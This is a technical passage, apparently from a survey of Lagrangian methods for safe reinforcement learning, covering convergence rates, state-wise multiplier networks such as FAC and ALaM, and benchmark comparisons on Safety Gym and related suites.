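The table omits logarithmic factors and constants. All the methods assume the Slater condition. All the rates except Mondal and Aggarwal's are for policies with a separate probability for each action in each state. The entries for Montenegro and colleagues, Mondal and Aggarwal, the 2021 dual method and the fixed-length method follow the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

| Method | Updates for error ε | Constraints | Needs coverage | Other conditions |
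|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | one | no | floor on action probabilities |
| OPG-PD (2023) | log(1/ε) | one | yes | unique optimal visit frequencies, unknown constant |
| ReLOAD (2023) | no rate | several | no | proof covers visit frequencies only |
| Fixed-length episodes (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | several | no | |
| Montenegro and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε² | several | yes | constants may be unbounded |
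| Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) | 1/ε⁴ | one | no | Fisher matrix far from singular |
| Accelerated dual descent (2021) | 1/ε² | several | yes | nearly exact policy problems |
| Augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | 1/ε⁶ | several | yes | nearly exact policy problems |
| Dual descent (October 2026) | 1/ε² | several | no | nearly exact policy problems |
| Single loop (October 2026) | 1/ε⁵ | several | no | separate last stage |
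| Single loop, good start (October 2026) | 1/ε^3.5 | several | no | separate last stage |

Ding and colleagues assume only the Slater condition in their theorem on RPG-PD, and they say the method does not need a starting distribution that covers every state. Lu and colleagues, however, list RPG-PD as needing such coverage.

A better exponent does not guarantee faster training. OPG-PD's log(1/ε) rate is better than every other rate once ε is small enough, but if C is tiny, this may happen only at errors far smaller than anyone needs. The main rates also assume exact action values. With estimated values, the theorems of Ding et al. and Lu et al. include an additional error that more updates do not remove.

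The rates for log-linear policies do not apply to neural networks whose features change during training. So far, the evidence for the October 2026 method comes from small problems with exact tables. Lu and colleagues compared its single-loop version, run after 50 initial policy steps, with RPG-PD, ReLOAD, the 2024 fixed-length method, accelerated dual descent and their own augmented Lagrangian method. They tuned every method by grid search and kept the best setting with a final violation of at most 0.001. The new method converged fastest and did not oscillate. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

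## Multipliers that depend on the state

A final policy that provably meets its limit can still be dangerous from some starting states, because the limit applies to the average cost over all of them. Suppose a delivery robot starts 80% of its trips on open floor and 20% in front of a narrow corridor. A collision has a cost of 1, so J_C is the probability of a collision, and the limit is 0.1. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 from either start, but it causes a collision in 40% of corridor trips and never on open floor. Driving slowly through the corridor earns 0.6 and causes no collisions.

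If the robot always drives fast, the average collision probability is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. This is below the limit, so the optimal multiplier is zero and the constraint does not change the policy. Yet the robot's collision probability in the corridor is 0.4, four times the limit.

### One constraint and one multiplier per state

A state-wise constraint applies the limit to each state separately. With V_C(s) for the expected cost from state s onwards, it requires

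V_C(s) ≤ d for every starting state s from which some policy can achieve this.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) calls such states feasible. The exception for infeasible states is necessary because in some states no policy can prevent a violation. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit any obstacle closer than that.

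In the corridor, the state-wise limit allows the robot to drive fast on at most 25% of trips. Its return there is then 0.7, and its average return drops from 1 to 0.94.

Each constraint needs its own multiplier, so λ becomes a function of the state:

L(π, λ) = E[V_R(s) − λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)],

where the average is over starting states. The best value of λ(s) depends on how hard the limit is to meet from s. Suppose some further trips start with the robot already sliding towards a wall, and even the best policy hits the wall 30% of the time.

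| Starting state | Lowest possible collision probability | Collision probability at the solution | Best λ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sliding | 0.3 | 0.3 | grows without bound |

On open floor the constraint is slack, so the multiplier is zero by complementary slackness. In the corridor, driving fast earns 0.4 more and adds 0.4 to the collision probability, so the multiplier is 1. All mixtures of fast and slow driving then tie, as in the two-action example. For a sliding robot the violation is always at least 0.2, so each plain update with η_λ = 0.1 raises the multiplier by at least 0.02.

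Implementations cap the multiplier because infeasible states would otherwise dominate the training of the shared policy network. If one state in a batch of 100 has a multiplier of 1,000 and the others have a multiplier of 1, that state's cost gets about ten times as much weight as the costs of the other 99 combined.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so no program can store a multiplier for each. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) instead trains a multiplier network λ_ξ(s) with parameters ξ. Its policy step is that of SAC-Lagrangian, with λ_ξ(s) in place of λ. For a replayed state s and an action a from the current policy, the multiplier step is

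ξ ← ξ + η_λ(Q_C(s, a) − d)∇λ_ξ(s),

where ∇λ_ξ(s) is the gradient with respect to ξ. The definition covers only starting states, but the algorithm applies the constraint to all replayed states, and so to the middle of episodes as well.

Ma and colleagues updated the multiplier network a third as often as the policy and started training it only when the cost had come close to the limit. The late start reduces early windup.

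They first tested FAC on three simulated robots with a speed limit of 1.5. FAC had the highest average return on all three and stayed below the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 1.67 and 1.52 on two of them. On two Safety Gym tasks, at most 10% of actions could be dangerous. Ma and colleagues counted the episodes that exceeded this share:

| Task and algorithm | Return | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes out of 100 |
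|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton, FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| PointButton, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| PointButton, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| CarGoal, FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| CarGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

With a single multiplier, the average cost settles near the limit, so about half the episodes end up above it. During training, TRPO-Lagrangian also left about half the states in a batch above the limit. But FAC's average was also far below 10%. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% would have prevented many dangerous episodes too, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. FAC was also off-policy, unlike the other algorithms.

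If every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average, as Ma and colleagues prove, so the state-wise solution can never earn more than the solution for the average limit. In the corridor example it earns less. FAC's higher returns on the speed-limit tasks must therefore come from better learning. A theorem in the paper wrongly states that the state-wise solution earns at least as much as the solution for the average limit. Its proof relies on a false lemma, that minimizing a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other. The result is in fact convex. For example, minimizing x² + y² over y leaves x².

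The multiplier network can also be used to flag states that may be infeasible. Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite on the Safety Gym tasks. In one episode, moving blocks closed in on the robot, the multiplier rose above 2, and the robot turned and waited. When the blocks had moved away, the multiplier fell and the robot continued. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since it comes from the average ratio of the reward and cost gradients, which is the typical size of a *finite* multiplier. A feasible state where caution sacrifices an unusually large amount of reward would therefore look infeasible.

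### From accumulated cost to the worst moment

V_C(s) still adds up cost over time, so a state-wise limit of 10 allows a short collision from every state. Setting the limit to zero doesn't fully solve this. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cost that equals 1 only after a dangerous action gives the agent no learning signal until it has been in danger, and none once the policy is safe.

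They kept the multiplier network but constrained a hand-designed safety index instead, which rises before anything goes wrong. For collisions, a simple version is

φ = (minimum distance)² − (distance)² + approach speed.

With a minimum distance of 1, a robot standing still 2 metres from an obstacle has an index of −3. If it approaches the obstacle at a speed of 4, the index is 1. The constraint requires a positive index to fall by a set amount at each step and forbids a negative one from rising above zero. The trained policies had no violations in any experiment, but the designer has to choose an index suited to the robot.

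Yu, Ma and colleagues instead learn a measure of future danger in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The designer provides a function h(s) that is positive when state s breaks a rule. For a drone that must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, h is the larger of 0.5 − height and height − 1.5. The safety value V_h(s) is the largest h the policy will encounter from s onwards, and the constraint is V_h(s) ≤ 0. If h takes the values −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4 over an episode, the safety value at the start is 0.2, and the safe steps cannot offset it.

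A critic can learn this value because it follows a recursion. If s′ is the next state,

V_h(s) = max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

To make the critic's training converge, Yu and colleagues add a discount:

V_h(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

Because of the discount, the critic can classify a state as safe even when a violation is certain but many steps away. Suppose h is −0.5 at every step until a violation of 0.1 occurs. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value n steps before the violation is −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99ⁿ, which is negative, and therefore safe according to the critic, when n is 19 or more.

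The policy maximizes return minus λ(s)V_h(s), with λ(s) capped. At infeasible states the multiplier rises to the cap, so if the cap is high enough, the policy minimizes the worst violation there regardless of reward. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for finite problems, under step-size conditions like those for RCPO.

They first checked the method on a simple moving object with limited acceleration, for which a numerical solver can compute the feasible states. The learned set closely matched the solver's. They then had a simulated drone follow a circle whose top and bottom lay outside the permitted heights. With the method, the drone learned to follow the circle within the permitted range and to avoid violations where the circle left it. SAC-Lagrangian earned more reward but violated the height limits, and with a hand-designed barrier function the drone only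 flew horizontally. On three Safety Gym tasks, the method had the lowest violation rates by the end of training. The versions with hand-designed functions did worse there even though they also had multiplier networks, so the choice of what to constrain matters. The method had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, constrain the probability of survival. For a fixed policy in a random environment, this probability eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. At a factor of 0.999, it falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. Keeping the factor above a target is equivalent to a condition on every state–action pair, so their multiplier Λ(s, a) depends on the action too. The Lagrangian multiplies Λ by

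min(ε, amount by which the pair exceeds its requirement),

with a very small positive ε. The policy gains almost nothing from exceeding the requirement, while the multiplier can still come down slowly. Jang and colleagues include ε to stop Λ from exploding, although it cannot do so at a pair where no policy meets the requirement. On four simulated tasks, EigenSafe balanced reward and safety better than unconstrained SAC and two other safe methods. Those methods differ from it in more than the multiplier, so the result doesn't show that Λ has to depend on the state and action.

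### Why a multiplier network oscillates more

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that FAC still oscillated and was sensitive to how they updated the multiplier network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a network is harder to stabilize than a single number. (This is not the group behind ADRC.)

A network shares its parameters between states, so an update at one state changes the multiplier at others. Take a linear network with λ(s) = w·f(s), where f(s) is a list of features. A hazardous state has features (1, 0), and a safe state nearby has features (0.8, 0.6). Their violations are 5 and −1. With η_λ = 0.1, separate multipliers would change by +0.5 and −0.1. The network's multipliers change by

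hazardous state: 0.1 × (5 − 0.8 × 1) = +0.42

safe state: 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 − 1) = +0.30.

The penalty at the safe state goes up although its cost is below the limit, and the policy becomes too cautious there.

Once the policy has learned to avoid the hazard, new data come mostly from safe states. An update on the safe state alone lowers its multiplier by 0.1 and the hazardous state's by 0.08, without any new evidence about the hazard. After enough of these updates, the penalty is gone and the policy returns to the hazard.

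The network also makes the multiplier's step size vary between states. A gradient step changes λ(s) in proportion to |∇λ_ξ(s)|², so the same violation moves the multiplier nine times as far at a state where this gradient is three times as long.

### ALaM

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), changes both the policy step and the multiplier step. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of future violations from state s, which should be zero. The policy step applies the quadratic penalty from the scalar method at each state, so its effective multiplier is

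max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

If the policy becomes less safe at s, the penalty there rises at once, before the network has learned anything.

In the multiplier step, ALaM uses this effective multiplier as the target at each replayed state and trains the network to minimize the squared error. In the linear example with ρ = 0.1 and both multipliers at 1, the targets are 1.5 and 0.9. One gradient step of the same size as before gives 1.42 and 1.30, the same as plain gradient ascent, because the initial error is −ρF. The methods differ from the second step on. The safe state's multiplier is now 0.40 above its target, so the regression lowers it. After five steps the multipliers are 1.47 and 1.06, whereas five steps of plain ascent with the same violations would give 3.1 and 2.5.

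This correction requires the targets to stay fixed during the five steps, but the loss as printed computes them from the current network. If a program recomputed them before every step, the regression would reduce to plain ascent, apart from the cut-off at zero.

ALaM also adapts ρ. After each multiplier update, it raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, if a root-mean-square measure of the violation exceeds 1/ρ. Going from 1 to 5 takes at least 162 multiplier updates, or about 32,000 policy steps with one multiplier update every 200 policy steps.

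Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal multiplier function, meaning that averages over any fixed region converge but values at individual states need not. Any policy that the training sequence approaches in this weak sense is globally optimal. The proof assumes that each round solves the policy problem exactly and that the network can represent every multiplier function.

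It also assumes that the return is concave and F is convex in the policy, a function that assigns one action to each state. Obstacle avoidance violates this assumption. Steering left or right around an obstacle is safe, but the average of the two actions leads straight into it. Occupancy measures solve this problem for average constraints, but Zhang and colleagues say that extending them to infinitely many state-wise constraints is difficult.

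The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. The earlier one-state example with reward a, cost a² and a limit of 0 satisfies the stated assumptions but has no finite optimal multiplier. ALaM would raise λ forever in that example, although its policy would still approach the correct action, a = 0.

### The ALaM experiments

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds and 4 million steps per run. They raised the limit on F from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. At a discount of 0.99, this allows about one violation per 1,000 steps, far fewer than the common limit of 25. The higher limit also lets the multipliers decrease, which they could not do with a limit of zero and an accurate critic, as in the two-action example.

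The comparison is fairer than the one in the FAC paper because all its Lagrangian methods used SAC. SAC-Lagrangian, which has a single multiplier, and FAC both oscillated strongly. PID control and another augmented Lagrangian method oscillated less but often earned less reward. On the button tasks, SAC-Lagrangian often violated the constraints, while FAC and PID control were too conservative. ALaM had the best balance of return and cost over the eight tasks, and its results varied less from task to task.

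An ablation kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent. This version oscillated more and had worse returns and costs than full ALaM, so the penalty alone does not account for the improvement.

The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, where the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside obstacles, which it would leave sooner. FAC's network, by contrast, gave high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

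### When a single multiplier is enough

With a single multiplier, a policy can still be more cautious in dangerous places than in safe ones, because the policy and the cost critic both depend on the state. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right that a single multiplier makes a policy too cautious in safe places and too bold in dangerous ones. On open floor, fast and slow driving have the same collision probability, so the size of the collision penalty doesn't affect the choice. In the delivery example, a single multiplier of 1 would support the state-wise solution.

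A single multiplier is not enough when driving slowly gives up more reward in some places than in others. For example, the robot might also drive on a ramp where driving fast causes a collision 40% of the time, as in the corridor, but earns 0.8 more than driving slowly. The right multiplier is 2 on the ramp and 1 in the corridor. With a single multiplier of 1.5, the robot would always drive slowly in the corridor and always fast on the ramp. With a multiplier above 2, it would drive slowly in both, which is safe but gives up the fast driving that the limit allows on 25% of trips.

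If the limit is zero, this disadvantage disappears. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if the expected cost is zero from every starting state. As long as every starting state is feasible, the average and state-wise constraints accept the same policies. A multiplier network is still better if some starting states are infeasible. With a limit of zero, those states would make a single multiplier grow forever, and the policy would ignore reward everywhere. A network can confine the high penalty to the infeasible states, provided the penalty doesn't spread to neighbouring states.

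*GUARD*, a benchmark by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), compares FAC's multiplier network with a single multiplier at a cost limit of zero. It combines each with TRPO, using the same network sizes and training procedure. On tasks where different robots had to reach goals among eight hazards, rewards varied less between robots with the multiplier network, but costs were higher, especially for a swimming robot and a four-legged one. Across all robots, its rewards were higher in every type of task, and its costs were slightly higher in all but one.

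In these tests, then, the multiplier network bought reward at the expense of safety. But the objective that Zhao and colleagues print for it is

J_R − E[λ(s)(J_C − d)],

in which J_C is the cost of the whole policy. Since J_C − d is the same for every state, only the average of λ(s) matters, and the method is equivalent to a single multiplier with an unusual update. If the program follows this formula, the comparison says little about state-wise constraints. The benchmark also reports average costs, which cannot reveal whether the multiplier network made the most dangerous starting positions safer.

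## How well these algorithms perform in experiments

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a new method and use a Lagrangian algorithm as the baseline. A few studies compare existing algorithms. The oldest of these, Safety Gym, helped make PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian the standard baselines.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues combined three robots, three kinds of task and two densities of hazards to make 18 tasks. The layout changed in every episode, so an agent could not memorize a safe route. The limit was 25 for every task, and they ran each algorithm with three random seeds. Training lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo.

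The main alternative was constrained policy optimization (CPO), an extension of TRPO. At every update, CPO approximates return and cost near the current policy and solves for the best step that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. It therefore recalculates its penalty at each update, while a Lagrangian method carries its penalty over from the previous update and adjusts it. Joshua Achiam co-invented CPO and co-authored Safety Gym.

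The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, with unconstrained PPO scaled to 1. "Excess cost" is the part of the final cost above the limit.

| | Return | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO achieved much higher reward than the Lagrangian methods but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods ranked higher because Ray and colleagues place every policy that meets the cost limit above every policy that breaks it. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* called them "surprisingly better than CPO", since the original CPO paper had found the opposite. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's weaker result to approximation errors. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original paper had used to shape the cost,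 and they warn that their hand-tuning may not show any algorithm at its best.

The Lagrangian methods earned much lower returns when they stayed within the cost limit. On the Doggo tasks, unconstrained PPO learned to walk, but PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. A low cost on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the robot learned to move safely, because a robot that hardly moves also has a low cost.

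Despite their low returns, the simple methods were attractive baselines because they roughly met the limits and needed only a small change to a familiar algorithm. Sootla and colleagues credit Ray's group with the first Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC. CPO did less badly in later tests. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues tested it on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, which it exceeded by at most 8.3, compared with at most 1.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

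### GUARD and Safety-Gymnasium

Zhao and colleagues compared seven constrained algorithms and plain TRPO in GUARD. All eight used the same TRPO code and network sizes, which makes the comparison of safety mechanisms cleaner. None of the Lagrangian or CPO-type methods reliably met the cost limit of zero, though they reduced cost compared to TRPO.

TRPO-Lagrangian balanced reward and cost well across the five types of task, but its rewards were not exceptional. It also struggled to earn reward with robot arms, probably in part because the cost limit was zero. With that limit, the plain update can never lower the multiplier.

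GUARD gives conflicting summaries of a third family of algorithms, which add a safety layer that corrects each proposed action. In its overview, GUARD reports that these methods reduce cost more than the others do, but in a closer comparison on four selected tests, it ranks Lagrangian methods safest and safety layers last. The choice of robots may explain the difference, since safety layers worked well on simple robots and failed on complex ones such as the four-legged Ant. The "Lagrangian" group in the four-test comparison also includes an algorithm with a logarithmic barrier and no learned multiplier, which performed worst in the group.

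Safety-Gymnasium, also from 2023, includes all the Safety Gym tasks and tasks in which robots run under a speed limit. Zhao and colleagues criticize its narrow choice of robots and constraints for locomotion. All the later comparisons below still use its tasks, so the evidence on Lagrangian methods depends heavily on one family of simulated robots.

### Return–cost curves from fixed multipliers

The largest study of the multiplier itself is by Spoor and colleagues, in a version from March 2026. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks for the Point robot and four running tasks. For each task, they tested 25 fixed multipliers, and then each of three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits. They used ten seeds per configuration, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. The study took about 57,000 core-hours.

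Each fixed multiplier gives one point on a return–cost curve, averaged over the last 5% of training. In the earlier examples, the circling robot's curve is steep and then flattens, and the hopping robot's curve has two steep stretches. On the button task the curve is close to a straight line, so tightening the limit by a given amount reduces return by about the same amount everywhere. A designer can use these shapes to see where a slightly looser limit would increase return a lot.

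The curves' slopes are hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues call the running tasks more restrictive because their curves are steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to the different scales of return and cost. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make any curve 100 times steeper without changing the task.

In every run behind these curves, the weight on cost was λb, where b is the gradient ratio from Stooke and colleagues, so the weight changed during training even when λ was fixed. With exact gradients, this ratio makes the optimal multiplier 1, as explained earlier, so any fixed λ below 1 would keep pushing the policy towards more reward, and any fixed λ above 1 towards less cost.

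The measured curves still contain many trade-offs between reward and cost, probably because sampling noise determines much of the length of both gradients. The multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit ranged from 0.07, for the hopping robot at a limit of 400, to 7.95, for the button task at a limit of 10. These multipliers are not slopes of the curves, and they would not be suitable weights for an implementation without the rescaling.

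### Fixed, plain and PID multipliers at two limits

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier for each limit with the plain update and PID control. The table shows some of their results as return / cost, with costs above the limit in bold.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Plain update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** |
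| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** |
| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / **26.7** | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / **29.8** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / **27.8** | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / **506** | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

No method was consistently best. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the plain update had the highest reward in seven of the 16 settings, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three methods had an average cost above the limit. The best method for a given task often changed with the limit.

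Of the 48 average costs, 18 exceeded their limits, seven with the fixed multiplier, seven with PID control and four with the plain update. The plain update never exceeded a limit of 25 by more than 2.8, but PID control ended with a cost of 27.5 on PointGoal when the limit was 10.

The low gains probably caused that failure. Spoor and colleagues used only one PID setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, the best fixed multiplier was 4.67, and the learned one started at 1. To reach 4.67, the violations had to add up to about 36,700, an average of 21 over the run's 1,750 updates. The final violation was only 17.5, so the run may have been too short for the multiplier to get there.

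The proportional term was too small to matter, adding only 0.00175 to the multiplier at a violation of 17.5. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.1 in their own test with the gradient ratio, which is at least 100 times as strong even if their costs were scaled down by a factor of ten. The comparison therefore mostly tests a slow integral update against a faster plain one and provides little evidence about damping. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and acknowledge that other gains need testing.

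The fixed multiplier was a poor reference for the best achievable result. Its cost was 4.8 on PointCircle, against a target of 25, and 506 on Ant, against a target of 400. Spoor and colleagues attribute a similar miss on PointButton, where the cost was 14.1 at a limit of 25, to smoothing. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Since costs cannot be negative, most seeds probably ended well below the limit and a few far above it. A near-tie between a low-cost and a high-cost policy, as at λ = 1 in the two-action example, would produce this pattern.

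Training failures also distort the averages. On Ant, the plain update's average return fell from 3,387 at a limit of 25 to 2,727 at a limit of 400, even though loosening a limit can never reduce the best possible return. PID control's average return also fell, and its standard deviation at the looser limit was 4,392, twice the average. When results for the same rule vary this much between seeds, differences between update rules are weak evidence that one rule is better.

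Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at two or more limits, including one where the curve is steep and one where it is flat. For PointGoal they suggest 15 and 40. They also ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than they need, since a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it.

### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

All these main results are for PPO. Off-policy algorithms should need fewer steps because they reuse old data. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026; not the group behind PMD-PD) compared on-policy and off-policy algorithms after equal numbers of steps, 1 million for most running robots and 3 million for the humanoid and the navigation tasks. It used a limit of 25 and five seeds, and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes.

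The off-policy methods were SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, which builds on an algorithm with a deterministic policy. The on-policy methods were CPO and CUP, which uses a projection to correct each policy update towards the limit. The table again gives return / cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20.6 / 21.3 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 |
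| CarGoal | 34.8 / **25.9** | 29.9 / **27.3** | 12.1 / **29.6** | 17.2 / 11.9 |
| PointButton | 32.6 / **26.9** | 34.7 / 16.5 | 12.0 / **31.1** | 6.9 / 24.4 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,096 / **72.9** | 1,105 / **61.1** | 1,386 / 10.9 |
| Walker2d | 921 / **27.1** | 2,680 / 14.1 | 1,520 / **44.9** | 2,136 / **119.4** |

On the navigation tasks, the off-policy methods earned between 1.7 and 5 times as much reward as the on-policy methods. On the running tasks, neither kind was clearly better. Liu and colleagues point out that the on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. The table therefore measures learning speed more than final performance. It also doesn't include PPO-Lagrangian.

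In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the off-policy method CVPO for 5 million steps on seven tasks, with a cost limit of 25. CVPO updates its policy by solving a constrained problem within a trust region. It had a clearly higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on only two tasks, and on one of them, PointButton, its cost was 53.6, compared with 33.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. All three algorithms had a return of 0 on the Doggo task, although the paper's text says that model-free algorithms learned it.

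*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) reports that its method reached high returns in fewer steps than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which is further evidence that off-policy training saves steps. It also reports that the method's cost varied less around the limit, but this may be because the method adds several reward critics and a different optimizer to SAC.

The advantage may reverse with plenty of data. Spoor and colleagues ran a preliminary test of SAC-Lagrangian on PointCircle, using 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds, and found that it achieved a worse trade-off between return and cost than PPO-Lagrangian. The test covered only one task, and the SAC policy's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 60 times lower than PPO's, may have hurt its performance.

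Reusing data, as off-policy methods do, doesn't seem to make it easier to stay within the cost limit. Liu and colleagues also ran PID-controlled versions of SAC and TD3. Across the four Lagrangian variants and eight tasks, 12 of 32 average costs exceeded 25. In Spoor's PPO experiments, costs exceeded their limits in 11 of 32 cases with the two learned multipliers. Off-policy methods also risk a biased cost critic, as described earlier, and a few of their violations were large.

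### Why the rankings change

Results for the same algorithm differ greatly between papers, even on the same task with the same cost limit of 25. The table gives each result as return / cost.

| Algorithm and task | One study | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Hopper | Spoor and colleagues: 1,683 / 24.5 | Belouadah and colleagues: 607 / 22.6 |
| PPO with PID control, PointGoal | Spoor and colleagues: 24.7 / 30.8 | Belouadah and colleagues: 6.4 / 25.1 |
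| CVPO, PointButton | Latyshev and colleagues: 10.1 / 53.6 | Liu and colleagues: 32.4 / 25.1 |

The first two rows come from the same software library, OmniSafe, although the two studies average their results differently. In the last row, the better result took fewer steps. Its return also nearly equals the 33.4 that Latyshev and colleagues got from an unconstrained agent, which had a cost of 103. The two set-ups may therefore differ in more than the training of CVPO. Gaps of this size are larger than most improvements reported for new methods, so a score copied from another paper is a poor baseline.

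Even within one study, the ranking of methods can depend on the task. Belouadah and colleagues found that PID control earned a higher reward than the plain update on HalfCheetah (2,798 versus 1,841) but a lower one on PointGoal (6.4 versus 21.8).

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on four tasks with stricter cost limits. The four Lagrangian variants exceeded the limit in 6 of 16 cases at a limit of 25, in 9 at 15 and in 12 at 5. A method that looks safe at the customary limit of 25 may therefore fail at the limit a real application would need. Chance also affects the results. On Hopper, TD3-Lagrangian had an average cost of 73 at a limit of 25, 7 at 15 and 390 at 5.

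A strict pass mark exaggerates small differences. In Spoor's results, the plain update failed with a cost of 25.5 on PointGoal and 25.35 on PointPush, while PID control passed with 24.9 on PointButton. Both failures exceeded the limit by amounts well within the noise of ten seeds. A user willing to tolerate slightly higher costs would rank the methods differently.

Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 2 and 25. On PointPush, the stricter limit led to a higher final cost (33.5 compared with 24.2) but a lower cost over the whole of training (12.3 per 1,000 steps compared with 27.6). The stricter limit was therefore safer for a robot that learns in the real world, but worse for one that learns in a simulator, where only the final policy's cost matters.

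Measures of safety during training also differ. Ray and colleagues recommend the average cost per step, which counts every unsafe event but, as they acknowledge, cannot distinguish steady behaviour from large swings. Belouadah and colleagues measure the share of epochs above the limit but ignore the first 30% of training, so early overshoot does not affect their score. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations-research problems, tracks the average number of constraint breaches per episode throughout training.

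**Tuning.** A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look good. Zhao and colleagues tuned the multiplier's learning rate as well as the parameters specific to the other methods. Sootla and colleagues tuned their PID baseline considerably and still found no significant improvement over the plain update. The ADRC study used the same PID gains on every task, although different gains would have narrowed the gap between the methods on at least one. Belouadah and colleagues used different correction strengths for running and navigation in their own method. Liu and colleagues ran all baselines under the same environment settings, but chose the number of candidate actions in their own method separately for the two kinds of task.

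A single bad seed can dominate an average. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, SAC-Lagrangian had the highest average return on HalfCheetah, 3,322. Its cost averaged 195, with a standard deviation of 389. One seed with a cost of about 975 per episode and four with a cost near zero would produce almost exactly these cost figures. The returns fit the same explanation, with one seed at about 10,200 and the other four at about 1,600. If so, four of the five policies were safe but slow, and the fifth far exceeded the cost limit.
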